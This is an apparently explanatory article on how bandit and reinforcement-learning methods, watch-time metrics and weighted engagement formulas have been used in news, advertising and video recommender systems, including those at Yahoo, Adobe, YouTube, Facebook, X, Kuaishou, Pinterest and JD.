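|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bandit with random exploration | No | 1.596 | – |
| Bandit with an uncertainty bonus | No | 1.594 | 0% |
| Separate bonus bandit for each of five reader groups | Yes | 1.781 | 11.6% |
| Linear model with random exploration | Yes | 1.769 | 10.8% |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1.795 | 12.5% |

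Most of the 12.5% gain, the study's best-known result, came from using information about the visitor. A linear model that explored at random gained 10.8%, and dividing readers into five groups did almost as well as LinUCB. The bonus helped more in the traffic set aside for exploration, where LinUCB got about 26% more clicks than the linear model with random exploration. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the events, a version of LinUCB that shared some of its weights between articles beat the basic bandit by 20%.

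Li and colleagues wrote about improving user satisfaction, but their reward was the click, which a misleading headline can also earn.

### Replaying old traffic

Li and colleagues compared the algorithms on Yahoo's log of past visits, not on live visitors. The log recorded only how each visitor responded to the article she saw, so they needed a way to test algorithms that would have chosen a different one.

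Their method, called replay, goes through the log one visit at a time and has the new algorithm choose an article. If the choice matches the article the visitor saw, replay counts the visitor's response and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, it discards the visit. Yahoo had chosen uniformly at random from $K$ articles, so replay keeps about one visit in $K$. With 20 articles, it would keep about 1.8 million of 36 million visits.

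Li and colleagues proved that the surviving visits have the same statistical distribution as live ones if visits are independent and visitors' tastes and the articles' appeal don't change over time. The old system must have chosen articles at random. If it had shown football stories only to people who liked football, the surviving visits would make football look more popular than it is. A separate paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), compared replay with live tests of several algorithms and found it accurate.

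*Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that a news article stays in use for between a few hours and two days, and that its click rate falls over that time. If replay discards 19 visits out of 20, the algorithm has only a twentieth of the usual visits to learn from before an article goes stale. Replay can therefore underrate algorithms that need more data to learn. The paper suggests this is probably why an algorithm that ignored visitor information won a public contest on Yahoo's data.

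Replay is also impractical for judging a long sequence of choices. With seven possible adverts and a visitor who comes five times, a log of randomly chosen adverts would match all five of a new policy's choices only once in 16,807 cases. Optimising for returning visitors therefore required another method.

### The returning visitor as a stranger

In 2015, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, working with the software company Adobe, took up the long-term problem in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*. They objected that almost all systems for choosing adverts treated each visit as if it came from a new person, drawn at random from the site's visitors, so ten visits by the same person counted as visits by ten different people.

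A contextual bandit's input may include the fact that this is a visitor's fourth visit, but the algorithm gives no credit to an earlier choice for bringing her back. The same is true of the bandit learner that recommended angry political clips.

Their example is a car maker's website. A greedy policy, which optimises only for the immediate click, offers every visitor a discount on a car, and visitors either take it or leave the site. A longer-term policy moves them through what marketers call a sales funnel. It might first show an attractive finance deal, then an advert praising the service department, and only later the discount. The early adverts may get fewer clicks than the discount would, but visitors return more often and, in the researchers' account, are more likely to buy.

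They proposed judging the two policies by different measures. Click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of visits. Lifetime value (LTV), as they define it, is the number of clicks divided by the number of *visitors*. A diagram in the paper, which Sutton and Barto reproduce in part, illustrates the difference with a row of circles for each visitor. Under the long-term policy, 4 visitors make 17 visits and click 6 times:

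$$\text{CTR} = \frac{6}{17} \approx 0.35, \qquad \text{LTV} = \frac{6}{4} = 1.5.$$

Under the greedy policy, half the visitors click and nobody returns, so CTR and LTV are both 0.5. The long-term policy has a lower CTR but three times the LTV. These numbers are hypothetical.

LTV rewards bringing people back because it is the product of two quantities:

$$\frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{visitors}} = \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{visits}} \times \frac{\text{visits}}{\text{visitors}}.$$

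In the diagram, this is 0.35 × 4.25 = 1.5. A policy can raise its LTV by making each visit more likely to produce a click or by increasing the number of visits. If it doubles the visits per person while the click rate falls by a third, LTV rises by a third, although the same change would be a failure if measured by CTR.

An extra visit can never lower LTV, because the reward is either 1 or 0 and nothing is subtracted for the visitor's time. Four return visits count the same whether the visitor comes back because she enjoys the site or because she can't find what she needs. Despite its name, LTV counts clicks rather than money, so the claim that the long-term policy earns more revenue depends on what the clicks are worth.

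### Fitted Q iteration at two banks

Theocharous and colleagues tested the idea on records from two banks' websites, which showed each visitor one of several offers. The first bank's campaign had 7 offers and about 200,000 interactions over a month, of which about 20,000 involved randomly chosen offers. The second had 12 offers and 4 million interactions, of which about 250,000 involved randomly chosen offers. Each visitor saw either random or targeted offers for the whole campaign. The researchers trained their policies on data from visitors who saw targeted offers, and used data from visitors who saw random offers for validation and testing. The data included the time since a visitor's last visit, how often the visitor had seen each offer, the visitor's location, and details such as age, income and home value.

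The greedy policy used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the chance of an immediate click on each offer. The long-term policy used fitted Q iteration, a version of Q-learning that learns from a fixed set of records. It started with the greedy policy's estimates. For each recorded visit, it calculated the same target as Q-learning, with a reward of 1 for a click and a discount factor of 0.9. It then trained new random forests to predict these targets, used their predictions to calculate better targets, and repeated the process.

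Suppose 6% of visitors to the car website click on the discount, but nobody who sees it returns. Only 3% click on the finance deal, but half of those who see it come back, and on that visit the best offer has a 20% chance of a click. The greedy policy compares 0.06 with 0.03 and shows the discount. After one round of fitted Q iteration, the discount is still worth 0.06, but the finance deal is worth 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the algorithm now chooses the finance deal.

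To test a policy without deploying it, the researchers weighted each recorded click by how much more likely the new policy was than the random one to show the offers that visitor had seen. Both new policies showed their preferred offer 90% of the time and otherwise picked another. With seven offers, a random policy shows each with probability 1/7, so each recorded offer that matches the new policy's preference multiplies the weight by 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. A click has a weight of almost 40 after two matches and 250 after three. The weighted average is correct in the long run, but a handful of visitors can dominate it.

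They therefore calculated a lower limit that the policy's true performance would exceed with a chosen level of confidence. One of their three methods makes no assumption about the shape of the data but is very cautious. The other two, a t-test and a resampling method called the bootstrap, give more useful limits but rely on assumptions that are not strictly true. The researchers say such checks ensure a policy's "safety", meaning that it is unlikely to perform worse than the one it replaces, regardless of whether it harms the visitor.

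At both banks, the greedy policy did best on CTR and fitted Q iteration did best on LTV, the measures they were respectively designed to improve, as the researchers had expected. They presented the results as graphs without stating the size of the gains. The first bank's graphs cover a range of roughly 4 to 6 clicks per hundred visits or visitors. *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a shorter account of the work on the first bank, reported that neither method beat random offers until the researchers discarded most of the information about visitors, which was apparently adding more noise than signal.

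The study shows that the two objectives can lead to different policies, but it is weak evidence that planning ahead is worth much. Only about 5% of the visits were repeat visits, so the policies had little chance to benefit from people coming back. People made about 1.05 visits each, compared with 4.25 in the diagram. The researchers also did not run a live trial to test whether the new policy brought customers back to a bank.

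### From the study to a product

Adobe still turned the method into a product, announcing a lifetime value algorithm for Target in March 2016. It explained the algorithm using Wimpy, the *Popeye* character who promises to pay on Tuesday for a hamburger today. Adobe reasoned that most people would rather have five hamburgers in a week than one now. It also said the algorithm works better on sites with a higher share of returning visitors.

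Few companies followed quickly. *Automatic Representation for Lifetime Value Recommender Systems* (2017) describes RL as "rarely used in practice" for this purpose because it is difficult to represent users, compute a policy and check it before use. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) that most recommender systems still relied on supervised learning or contextual bandits. They listed further obstacles, including changing tastes, very large catalogues and "recommendation fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to adverts or emails that arrive too often. By then some of the largest platforms had begun to use deep RL, but many had first made the simpler change of replacing clicks with watch time.

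## Watch time and weighted predictions: engagement ranking without reinforcement learning

Most large platforms built their feeds with supervised learning, although people often assume they used RL. Their models predict what a user will do with each item, their staff decide how much weight each response gets, and they run experiments to find which settings raise the company's metrics. When Twitter (now X) published its ranking code in March 2023, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it was the same kind of engagement prediction algorithm that most major platforms use.

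### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendation system in early 2011. His team set its machine learning models to maximise clicks, and views shot up. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team then noticed that users were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

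YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) announced that time watched would matter more than clicks, though clicks would still count. The post compared the old system to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. It added that a title or thumbnail can give a poor idea of the video.

In a second post, which Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates to August, YouTube was blunter about what the old system had rewarded: "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?" It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also gave commercial reasons. People watched over 4 billion hours a month on YouTube, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and more viewing gave YouTube's partners more chances to earn money.

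YouTube said that total viewing time rose immediately. Softpedia reported that the average time per view rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, but that views and total time both fell. With that increase in the average, total time would have fallen only if views dropped by more than 14%. Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views, so YouTube's account is more believable, although the company was judging its own decision.

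The August post also said YouTube was optimising for the whole viewing session, including the videos watched after the next one. In RL terms, that is a return with a discount factor above zero. A company can optimise for this return without RL, for example by labelling each past recommendation with the minutes the user watched during the rest of the visit and training a model to predict that number.

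### How the 2016 ranker predicted watch time

In 2016 three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, described the neural networks YouTube was then using. The second of the system's two stages, ranking, ordered videos by expected watch time.

Suppose users click on video A 10% of the times YouTube shows them its thumbnail and then watch for 1 minute, while they click on video B 4% of the time and watch for 8 minutes. Ranking by predicted clicks puts A first. The expected watch time per thumbnail shown is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 minutes for A and 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 minutes for B, so ranking by predicted watch time puts B first.

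The engineers got this prediction by modifying logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. The model produces a number $x$, and $e^x$ is its estimate of the odds of a click, meaning clicks divided by non-clicks. As *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) explains in a summary of the work, each click in the training data carried the time the user went on to watch. A click followed by eight minutes of viewing therefore counted eight times as much as one followed by a single minute, while each non-click counted once. If YouTube shows a video $N$ times and gets $k$ clicks with watch times $T_1, \dots, T_k$, the odds the model learns are

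$$e^x = \frac{T_1 + \cdots + T_k}{N - k}.$$

If each video is shown 1,000 times, A has 100 minutes of viewing and 900 non-clicks, a ratio of 0.11. B has 320 minutes and 960 non-clicks, a ratio of 0.33. Both ratios are close to the true averages of 0.10 and 0.32 minutes per showing. YouTube could therefore use $e^x$ directly as the predicted watch time when it ranked videos, as *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) also describes.

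The estimate is too high because the formula divides by the number of showings without a click instead of the total number of showings. The error is small when clicks are rare, but for a video that half of users click on, the estimate would be double the true figure. The method therefore somewhat favours videos with high click rates.

This is supervised learning, since every label records what a user did with one video. The label counts only the minutes spent on that video, so the ranking doesn't account for the video's effect on what the user watches next or whether she returns tomorrow. Although the ranker predicts minutes instead of clicks, it still leaves out future rewards, as a reinforcement learner with a discount factor of zero does.

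### A weighted sum of predictions

Watch time is a poor measure for a feed of short posts, where people may also reply, share or complain. Platforms such as X therefore predict several responses and rank posts by a weighted sum of the predictions. The terms can be probabilities, such as the chance of a reply, or amounts, such as seconds spent reading. Ranking by clicks alone or watch time alone uses a single term.

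The models learn the predictions from data, but people usually set the weights, because data on past behaviour doesn't show how many likes a complaint should cancel. Narayanan notes that Twitter kept its weights outside the main code because they needed frequent adjustment. Staff had already changed the published file once before he wrote about it.

Facebook made the best-known change of this kind in January 2018, when it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" such as conversations between friends. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal, using internal documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, reported that a like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment 30. The Journal also reported that Facebook's data scientists had concluded that the change was having unhealthy effects on news and politics,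 and that some European political parties had told the company they now posted more attacks on opponents because the feed rewarded them. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that it had staff working to limit abuse of the system.

The parties' complaint is about what people post, which an ordinary experiment on users can easily miss. If Facebook tries new weights on 1% of users, few politicians will change their style to suit the new weights. They will change it once everyone has those weights, but by then there is no comparison group.

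Facebook still infers people's interests from what they like, comment on and watch, along with thousands of other signals, according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026). Since October 2026 it has also used language models to let users describe in their own words what they want to see.

### The weights at X

Antipov (2026) reports that X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, and lists most of them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The 2023 figures below come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, except the figure for reports, which comes from the software company PostEverywhere.

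| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | – | 20 |
| Replying | 13.5 | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | – | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

The first version of the 2023 file gave replies a weight of 27, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply that the post's author then answered had a weight of 75.

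Changing the weights can reorder a feed even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a joke and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. She has a 2% chance of liking a provocative post and a 0.8% chance of replying. Counting only these two actions, the 2023 weights in the table give the joke a score of 0.077 and the provocative post 0.118. The August 2026 weights give the joke 0.06 and the provocative post 0.05, so the joke now ranks higher.

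*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the code, explains that the formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post already has, so some people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and claim that one report cancels 468 likes. X says that reports are, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so the report term takes away, on average, less than half of what the like term adds.

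X adjusts the scores after adding them up. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. It can also lift a little-seen post by a small account to about fifteenth place in the feed, which is a form of exploration. The code includes a bandit algorithm for choosing that post, but X had it switched off by default in August.

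X has changed the weights repeatedly since then. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick's reading of the release from about the start of December 2026, reports that the weight for "not interested" has gone from −43.2 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and now −55.72. The first two changes increased its magnitude by exactly 10% each and the last by 5%, which suggests that someone is adjusting it by hand.

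The larger penalty doesn't necessarily make the feed more sensitive to dislike, because only the ratios between weights affect the order. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty for "not interested" fell from 86 times the weight of a like in August to 79 times now. But the penalty grew by 29% relative to the weight of a copied link, which is still 20.

The December release also deals with posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. X's spam system labels these posts. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer add to the post's score. Each time X builds a feed, it now checks the top 200 candidates for these labels. The switch that turns the penalty on isn't in the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active, though he thinks it probably is.

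X has also moved closer to what YouTube did in 2012. In 2023, Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula seemed not to count how long people linger over a post, because he thought rewarding this would promote trashy content that people can't help staring at. By August 2026, the formula gave 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing. In October, Elon Musk announced models that predict viewing time and identify posts people read to the end, and he shared a chart of rising user time, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

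### The company as a learner

None of these ranking formulas contains an RL algorithm, but the company that maintains them still learns by trial and error. Let $\theta$ stand for everything staff can change about the feed, including its weights, models and layout, $\theta'$ for a variant they test, and $M$ for a metric such as total viewing time. The launch rule is roughly

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta' \quad \text{if} \quad M(\theta') > M(\theta).$$

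Each new variant starts from the previous winner, so a long series of A/B tests is a search for whatever raises the metric. YouTube followed this pattern later in 2012, when it extended ranking by watch time to its search results. It reported that the experiment had produced "less clicking, more watching" and expected viewing to rise across the site.

This outer loop can select for longer-term effects than the ranker inside it predicts. In a hypothetical two-week test of two sets of weights, people given the first set watch for 10 minutes per visit and visit five times, for a total of 50 minutes. People given the second watch for 9 minutes per visit but visit six times, for a total of 54. The company launches the second set, although no model predicted the extra visit and perhaps nobody at the company knows why it happened. If the weights brought people back by forming a habit or changing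 their tastes, the company has selected for that effect without intending to.

However, the loop can't measure effects that appear after the test ends. Facebook's experiment with removing its clickbait penalty would have looked like a success if it had ended after a month.

The comparison with RL is weaker in other ways. An RL recommender can try millions of actions a day, while a company can run far fewer experiments, each lasting days or weeks. Engineers also choose most variants because they have some reason to expect them to work, so their search is much less blind than that of Thorndike's cats.

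The most important difference is that people choose the metric and can refuse to launch a change that raises it. Views were growing quickly when Goodrow's team decided to stop using them as the measure. An RL algorithm rewarded for clicks would have kept optimising for clicks. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube's managers were still revising their measures that year and that executives had begun to talk about rewarding responsible content. The company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

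How much this freedom protects users depends on what the managers want. YouTube dropped clicks partly because they rewarded misleading thumbnails, but it also wanted a larger share of the hours people spent watching television, and watch time served both purposes. A manager who vetoes every launch that lowers revenue is making revenue another reward in the loop. A veto limits engagement optimisation only if someone is willing to block a launch that raises the engagement metric.

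## Reinforcement learning in large recommender systems, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, engineers at YouTube and Facebook began to publish accounts of using RL in their products. They kept the existing prediction models and weighted sums, and RL usually handled one part of the larger system, such as proposing candidates, setting the weights or adding an estimate of later rewards to the score. The most detailed account was *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019), which first appeared in December 2018.

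### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

The YouTube system is one of many candidate generators that propose videos for the homepage and the panel beside the current video. A separate ranking model scores the proposals, so the RL policy influences what users see but does not fully determine it.

The state, $s$, is a list of numbers that summarises the user's history. A recurrent neural network processes events in order and updates the list after each one, using the video and details such as the page, device and time. It skips recommendations that earned no reward, on the assumption that users hardly noticed them.

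Every video is a possible action, which makes millions of actions. Each video $a$ has its own list of numbers, $v_a$, and the policy gives a higher probability to videos whose numbers match the state:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,s^\top v_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\,s^\top v_{a'}}}.$$

$\theta$ stands for all the parameters the network learns. The sum runs over the whole catalogue, so the engineers estimate it from a sample during training. When a user opens the page, a fast search finds the most probable videos.

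The reward reflects various user activities and is zero if the user doesn't click the recommendation. The return is the sum of the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to cover an evening's viewing but too short to show whether the user comes back next week.

The policy learns by Williams's REINFORCE method, and the reason it works takes only a few lines. The objective $J$ is the average total reward $R(\tau)$ over every sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that could occur:

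$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

Changing $\theta$ changes only the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \ln P_\theta(\tau).$$

The probability of a sequence is a product of the policy's probabilities and the transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so each action needs only its own return $G_t$:

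$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Bigl[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

YouTube can therefore improve the policy without a model of how its users change.

### Learning from the logs of older systems

The average in the last formula is over sequences produced by the current policy, but YouTube's logs came from earlier versions of the policy and from other recommenders that worked quite differently. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policies behind the logs, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\beta(a \mid s)$.

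Suppose the old system showed a football video 90 times and a woodworking video 10 times. Users watched the football for 5 minutes each time and the woodworking for 10. The log contains 450 minutes of football and 100 of woodworking, so uncorrected updates would mostly strengthen football. If the new policy shows each video half the time, the ratios are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for football and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for woodworking. The weighted totals are 250 minutes for football and 500 for woodworking, which matches the two-to-one difference in watch time per showing.

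An exact correction would also multiply by the ratio for every later recommendation in the sequence, and a few records would then dominate the result, as in Adobe's tests. The engineers keep only the ratio for the current recommendation and cap it at $e^3$, or about 20. This makes the estimate slightly biased but much steadier. The hours of viewing credited to a recommendation therefore still reflect what the older systems showed next, which may differ from what the new policy would show.

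The logs did not contain the old probabilities, so the engineers trained a second output layer to predict, from the same user state, which video the older systems would choose.

In a small simulation of the correction's effect, ten items give rewards of 1 to 10, and the old policy picks the low-reward items most often. Without the correction, the new policy settles on probabilities proportional to each item's reward times its frequency in the log. By that formula, the best item gets a probability of 4.5%, while the two middle items get 13.6% each. With the correction, the policy learns to pick the best item every time.

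### The top-K multiplier

YouTube shows a page of videos at once, and the number of possible pages is far too large to learn about each one. Chen and colleagues assume that a user engages with at most one video on the page and that the return from a video doesn't depend on its neighbours. If the system draws $K$ videos independently from the policy and removes duplicates, a given video appears with probability

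$$\alpha(a \mid s) = 1 - \bigl(1 - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr)^K.$$

This is the probability that training should raise, so $\alpha$ replaces $\pi_\theta$ in the corrected update. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\nabla \ln \alpha = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\beta}\cdot K(1-\pi_\theta)^{K-1}\cdot\nabla \ln \pi_\theta.$$

The old update therefore needs only an extra multiplier, $K(1-\pi_\theta)^{K-1}$. With the 16 draws that YouTube used, it takes these values:

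| Probability under the policy | Chance of appearing on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 0.0005 |

The top-K correction sharply raises the probability of a promising video that rarely appears, but stops raising it once the video is almost certain to appear, which leaves probability for others. In another simulation, the system picks two of ten items. The first has a reward of 10, the second 9, and the other eight 1 each. The ordinary correction puts nearly all the probability on the first item and barely distinguishes the second from the rest, while the top-K version gives the second a substantial share.

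### What the YouTube experiments measured

Chen and colleagues ran a series of live experiments, each testing one addition to the system. The first addition was exploration. The system showed some of the most probable videos and drew the others from a larger set of likely ones, because picking videos at random would have produced inappropriate recommendations. Training on data from the 5% of users who received this mix raised viewing time by 0.07%.

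The correction for old logs made no significant difference to viewing time, but the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%. The share of proposals from outside the videos the old system proposed most often nearly tripled. The top-K multiplier brought the largest gain in viewing time, 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. YouTube adopted the multiplier, and when the engineers later set $K$ to 1, which removes it, viewing time fell by 0.66%. Raising the cap on the ratio from about 20 to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%, perhaps because the policy then learned too much from a few lucky records.

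The engineers took the rise in videos viewed as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. But the number of videos viewed fell in the top-K test, which they also counted as an improvement, so it can't be a reliable measure of enjoyment. The results show that correcting old logs and planning for a whole page are worthwhile. They don't show whether rewarding hours of later viewing beats rewarding the next click, because both groups in each experiment had the same reward and horizon.

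### SlateQ and the value of a list

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested planning ahead more directly, also on YouTube. Their method, SlateQ, estimates the long-term value of a slate, or list of videos. A hundred candidate videos can form about $6 \times 10^{19}$ ordered lists of ten, too many to learn a separate value for each.

SlateQ avoids this with two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from the list, and both the reward and her next state depend only on the item she picks. The value of a list $A$ is then an average of the values of its items, weighted by how likely she is to choose each:

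$$Q(s, A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s, A)\,\bar{Q}(s, i).$$

$\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the expected return if the user chooses item $i$, and choosing nothing counts as an item. The system can learn these values one item at a time with TD learning, and existing click models supply the choice probabilities. The second assumption isn't always true, since a thumbnail may make a user curious even if she doesn't click on it.

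Suppose a user chooses each option with probability proportional to its appeal, which is 3 for a sensational clip and 1 each for a cookery lesson, a documentary and choosing nothing. The long-term value is 5 minutes for the clip, 12 for the lesson, 10 for the documentary and 0 for choosing nothing. A list with the clip and the lesson has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.4 minutes. A list with the lesson and the documentary has an expected value of (12 + 10)/3 = 7.3 minutes, even though the user is more likely to choose nothing. The clip lowers the first list's value because it draws clicks away from the lesson.

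Finding the exact best list requires solving an optimisation problem for every page. The live system used a shortcut that ranks items by appeal times value. In this example the scores are 15 for the clip, 12 for the lesson and 10 for the documentary, so the shortcut would choose the worse list. Ie and colleagues offer no guarantee for the shortcut but found that it worked well in practice.

For three weeks, researchers replaced the prediction of immediate engagement in YouTube's homepage ranker with SlateQ's long-term estimate for a small share of users. The reward was engagement, and the horizon was capped at an undisclosed number of days. The comparison group's ranker had the same inputs and network design but predicted only immediate engagement. SlateQ users spent more time engaged in their sessions, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. The researchers showed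 the gain in a graph without stating its size and did not report launching the system.

### Send or drop: notifications at Facebook

Facebook's best-documented use of RL was for a simpler choice, whether to send a notification to someone's phone. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes this use and presents the open-source platform behind it, which trains RL systems on company data. The old system predicted how likely the person was to click on the notification or have a meaningful interaction because of it, and combined the predictions in a weighted sum. This credited a notification even if the person would have opened the app anyway.

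The new system used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, and it could either send or drop a notification. The reward counted later interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. For example, if the penalty is 0.5 and a person's expected activity is worth 10 points with or without a notification, sending is worth 9.5 and dropping is worth 10, so the system drops it. If a notification would raise another person's activity from 2 to 4, sending is worth 3.5 and dropping is worth 2, so the system sends it. Irritation affects the reward only through the fixed penalty or through lower activity later.

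A threshold kept the number of notifications close to that of the old system. Facebook first trained the policy on the old system's logs, and it initially did no better than that system. It began to do better as Facebook retrained it every day on data from its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement but give no figure, and Facebook replaced the supervised system for some types of notification. Facebook trained a similar model, for people who manage Facebook pages, on several weeks of data at a time. It raised their daily, weekly and monthly activity without the drop in click rate that earlier models had caused.

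Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem is worth treating as RL. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the main test is whether any feature of the state helps to predict the next state. If none does, RL adds nothing to a supervised score.

### Purchases and return visits as reward

Later systems optimised for rewards over days or weeks. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues at Meta applied TD learning to adverts in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The reward is 1 if a person does what the advertiser wants, such as buying or subscribing, and 0 otherwise. The system estimates rewards over about the next two weeks, with a discount factor of roughly 0.8 per day.

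Advertisers bid for each slot, so the engineers could not simply let an RL policy choose the adverts. They kept the auction's score and added an estimate of the purchases and subscriptions that would follow each advert if the existing system made all the later choices. The added term made up at most 8% of the total. In a six-week test with about 40 million people in each group, purchases and subscriptions rose by 4–10%, while the number of adverts shown stayed about the same. Because people visit daily, this method has more repeat visits to learn from than Adobe's researchers had at the two banks, where few people came back. Xu and colleagues don't mention a full launch. They describe the result as better long-term engagement, although the reward measures only outcomes the advertiser wants.

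Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used return visits as the reward. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained to minimise the time between a user leaving the app and reopening it. The policy's action is a set of eight weights for combining predictions such as watch time, likes and comments. It picks new weights each time a user's app requests another six videos, whereas staff at X set such weights for everyone. The discount factor is 0.95 per visit, so a gap 14 visits from now counts about half as much as the next one.

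After about 100 days, people in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often than those whose weights came from a standard search method. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and Kuaishou launched the system fully. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction, but, as with Adobe's lifetime value, a return visit counts the same whatever the reason. A learner with this horizon can also increase its reward by changing what people like, hence the concern about user tampering.

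A second Kuaishou project focused on the relationship between a viewer and a particular creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives rewards for clicks, longer views, follows and paid virtual gifts, summed over all of the pair's future interactions. Only about 0.01% of recommendations lead to a gift, so the model uses more common responses to help it learn about rare ones.

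In a test from July to October 2024 on live streams in the company's Kwai app, with 20% of users in the test group, revenue rose by 38.64% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). The number of people who sent gifts in a week rose by only 5.37%. If most of the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about 30% more, so most of the extra revenue seems to have come from heavier spending. Li and colleagues count this as a success for the platform but don't ask whether the givers were glad of it. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, where the reward was watch time, the gains were far smaller, at 0.131% in watch time and 0.021% in weekly retention. The model ran for 20% of users there too, and the researchers don't say whether the company extended it to everyone.

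All these figures come from people who built the systems, and companies have little reason to publish tests that failed.

### Training in a simulator

Pinterest's *RecoMind* instead learns from simulated users, using the company's existing prediction model as the simulator. The policy recommends a video, the model predicts how the user would respond, and the predicted response becomes part of the state. The policy can make millions of bad recommendations without showing them to real users, but it still explores only among the most promising quarter of the available videos.

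The reward is the predicted probability that the user saves the video. The engineers chose this over simulated saves, recorded as 1 or 0, because of an early comparison. The policy improved steadily when trained on the probability, but it had learned nothing after 500,000 samples with simulated saves. The discount factor is 0.75 per video, so a save five videos later counts 24% as much as an immediate one.

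In a live test, people watched 8.85% more videos and saved 3.69% more. Views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. These gains are large for a mature platform, but the comparison may overstate the method's benefit because the control group's ranker used only the predicted probability of a save, while large platforms usually combine many predictions. The engineers describe deploying the policy in this test but don't mention a full launch.

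### Generative recommenders

Since then, many companies have built generative recommenders, which produce the code for an item piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. A common way to train them with RL is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method first used for language models. The recommender generates several suggestions for the same user, a reward model scores them, and training makes the suggestions that score above the group's average more likely.

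*GenRec* (2026) describes such a system at the Chinese retailer JD. In a live test on JD's homepage, the generative model raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% before any RL. Adding RL with a variant of GRPO brought the gains to 9.5% and 8.7%. JD has fully deployed the RL version, but most of the improvement came from the generative model.

The reward model can also be wrong. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), ordinary GRPO combined with supervised training raised some of the reward model's scores but produced no significant change in what users did. The engineers then limited the RL updates to cases where the reward model seemed reliable, and in a later test the main engagement measure rose by 0.43%. The two tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so they can be compared only roughly.

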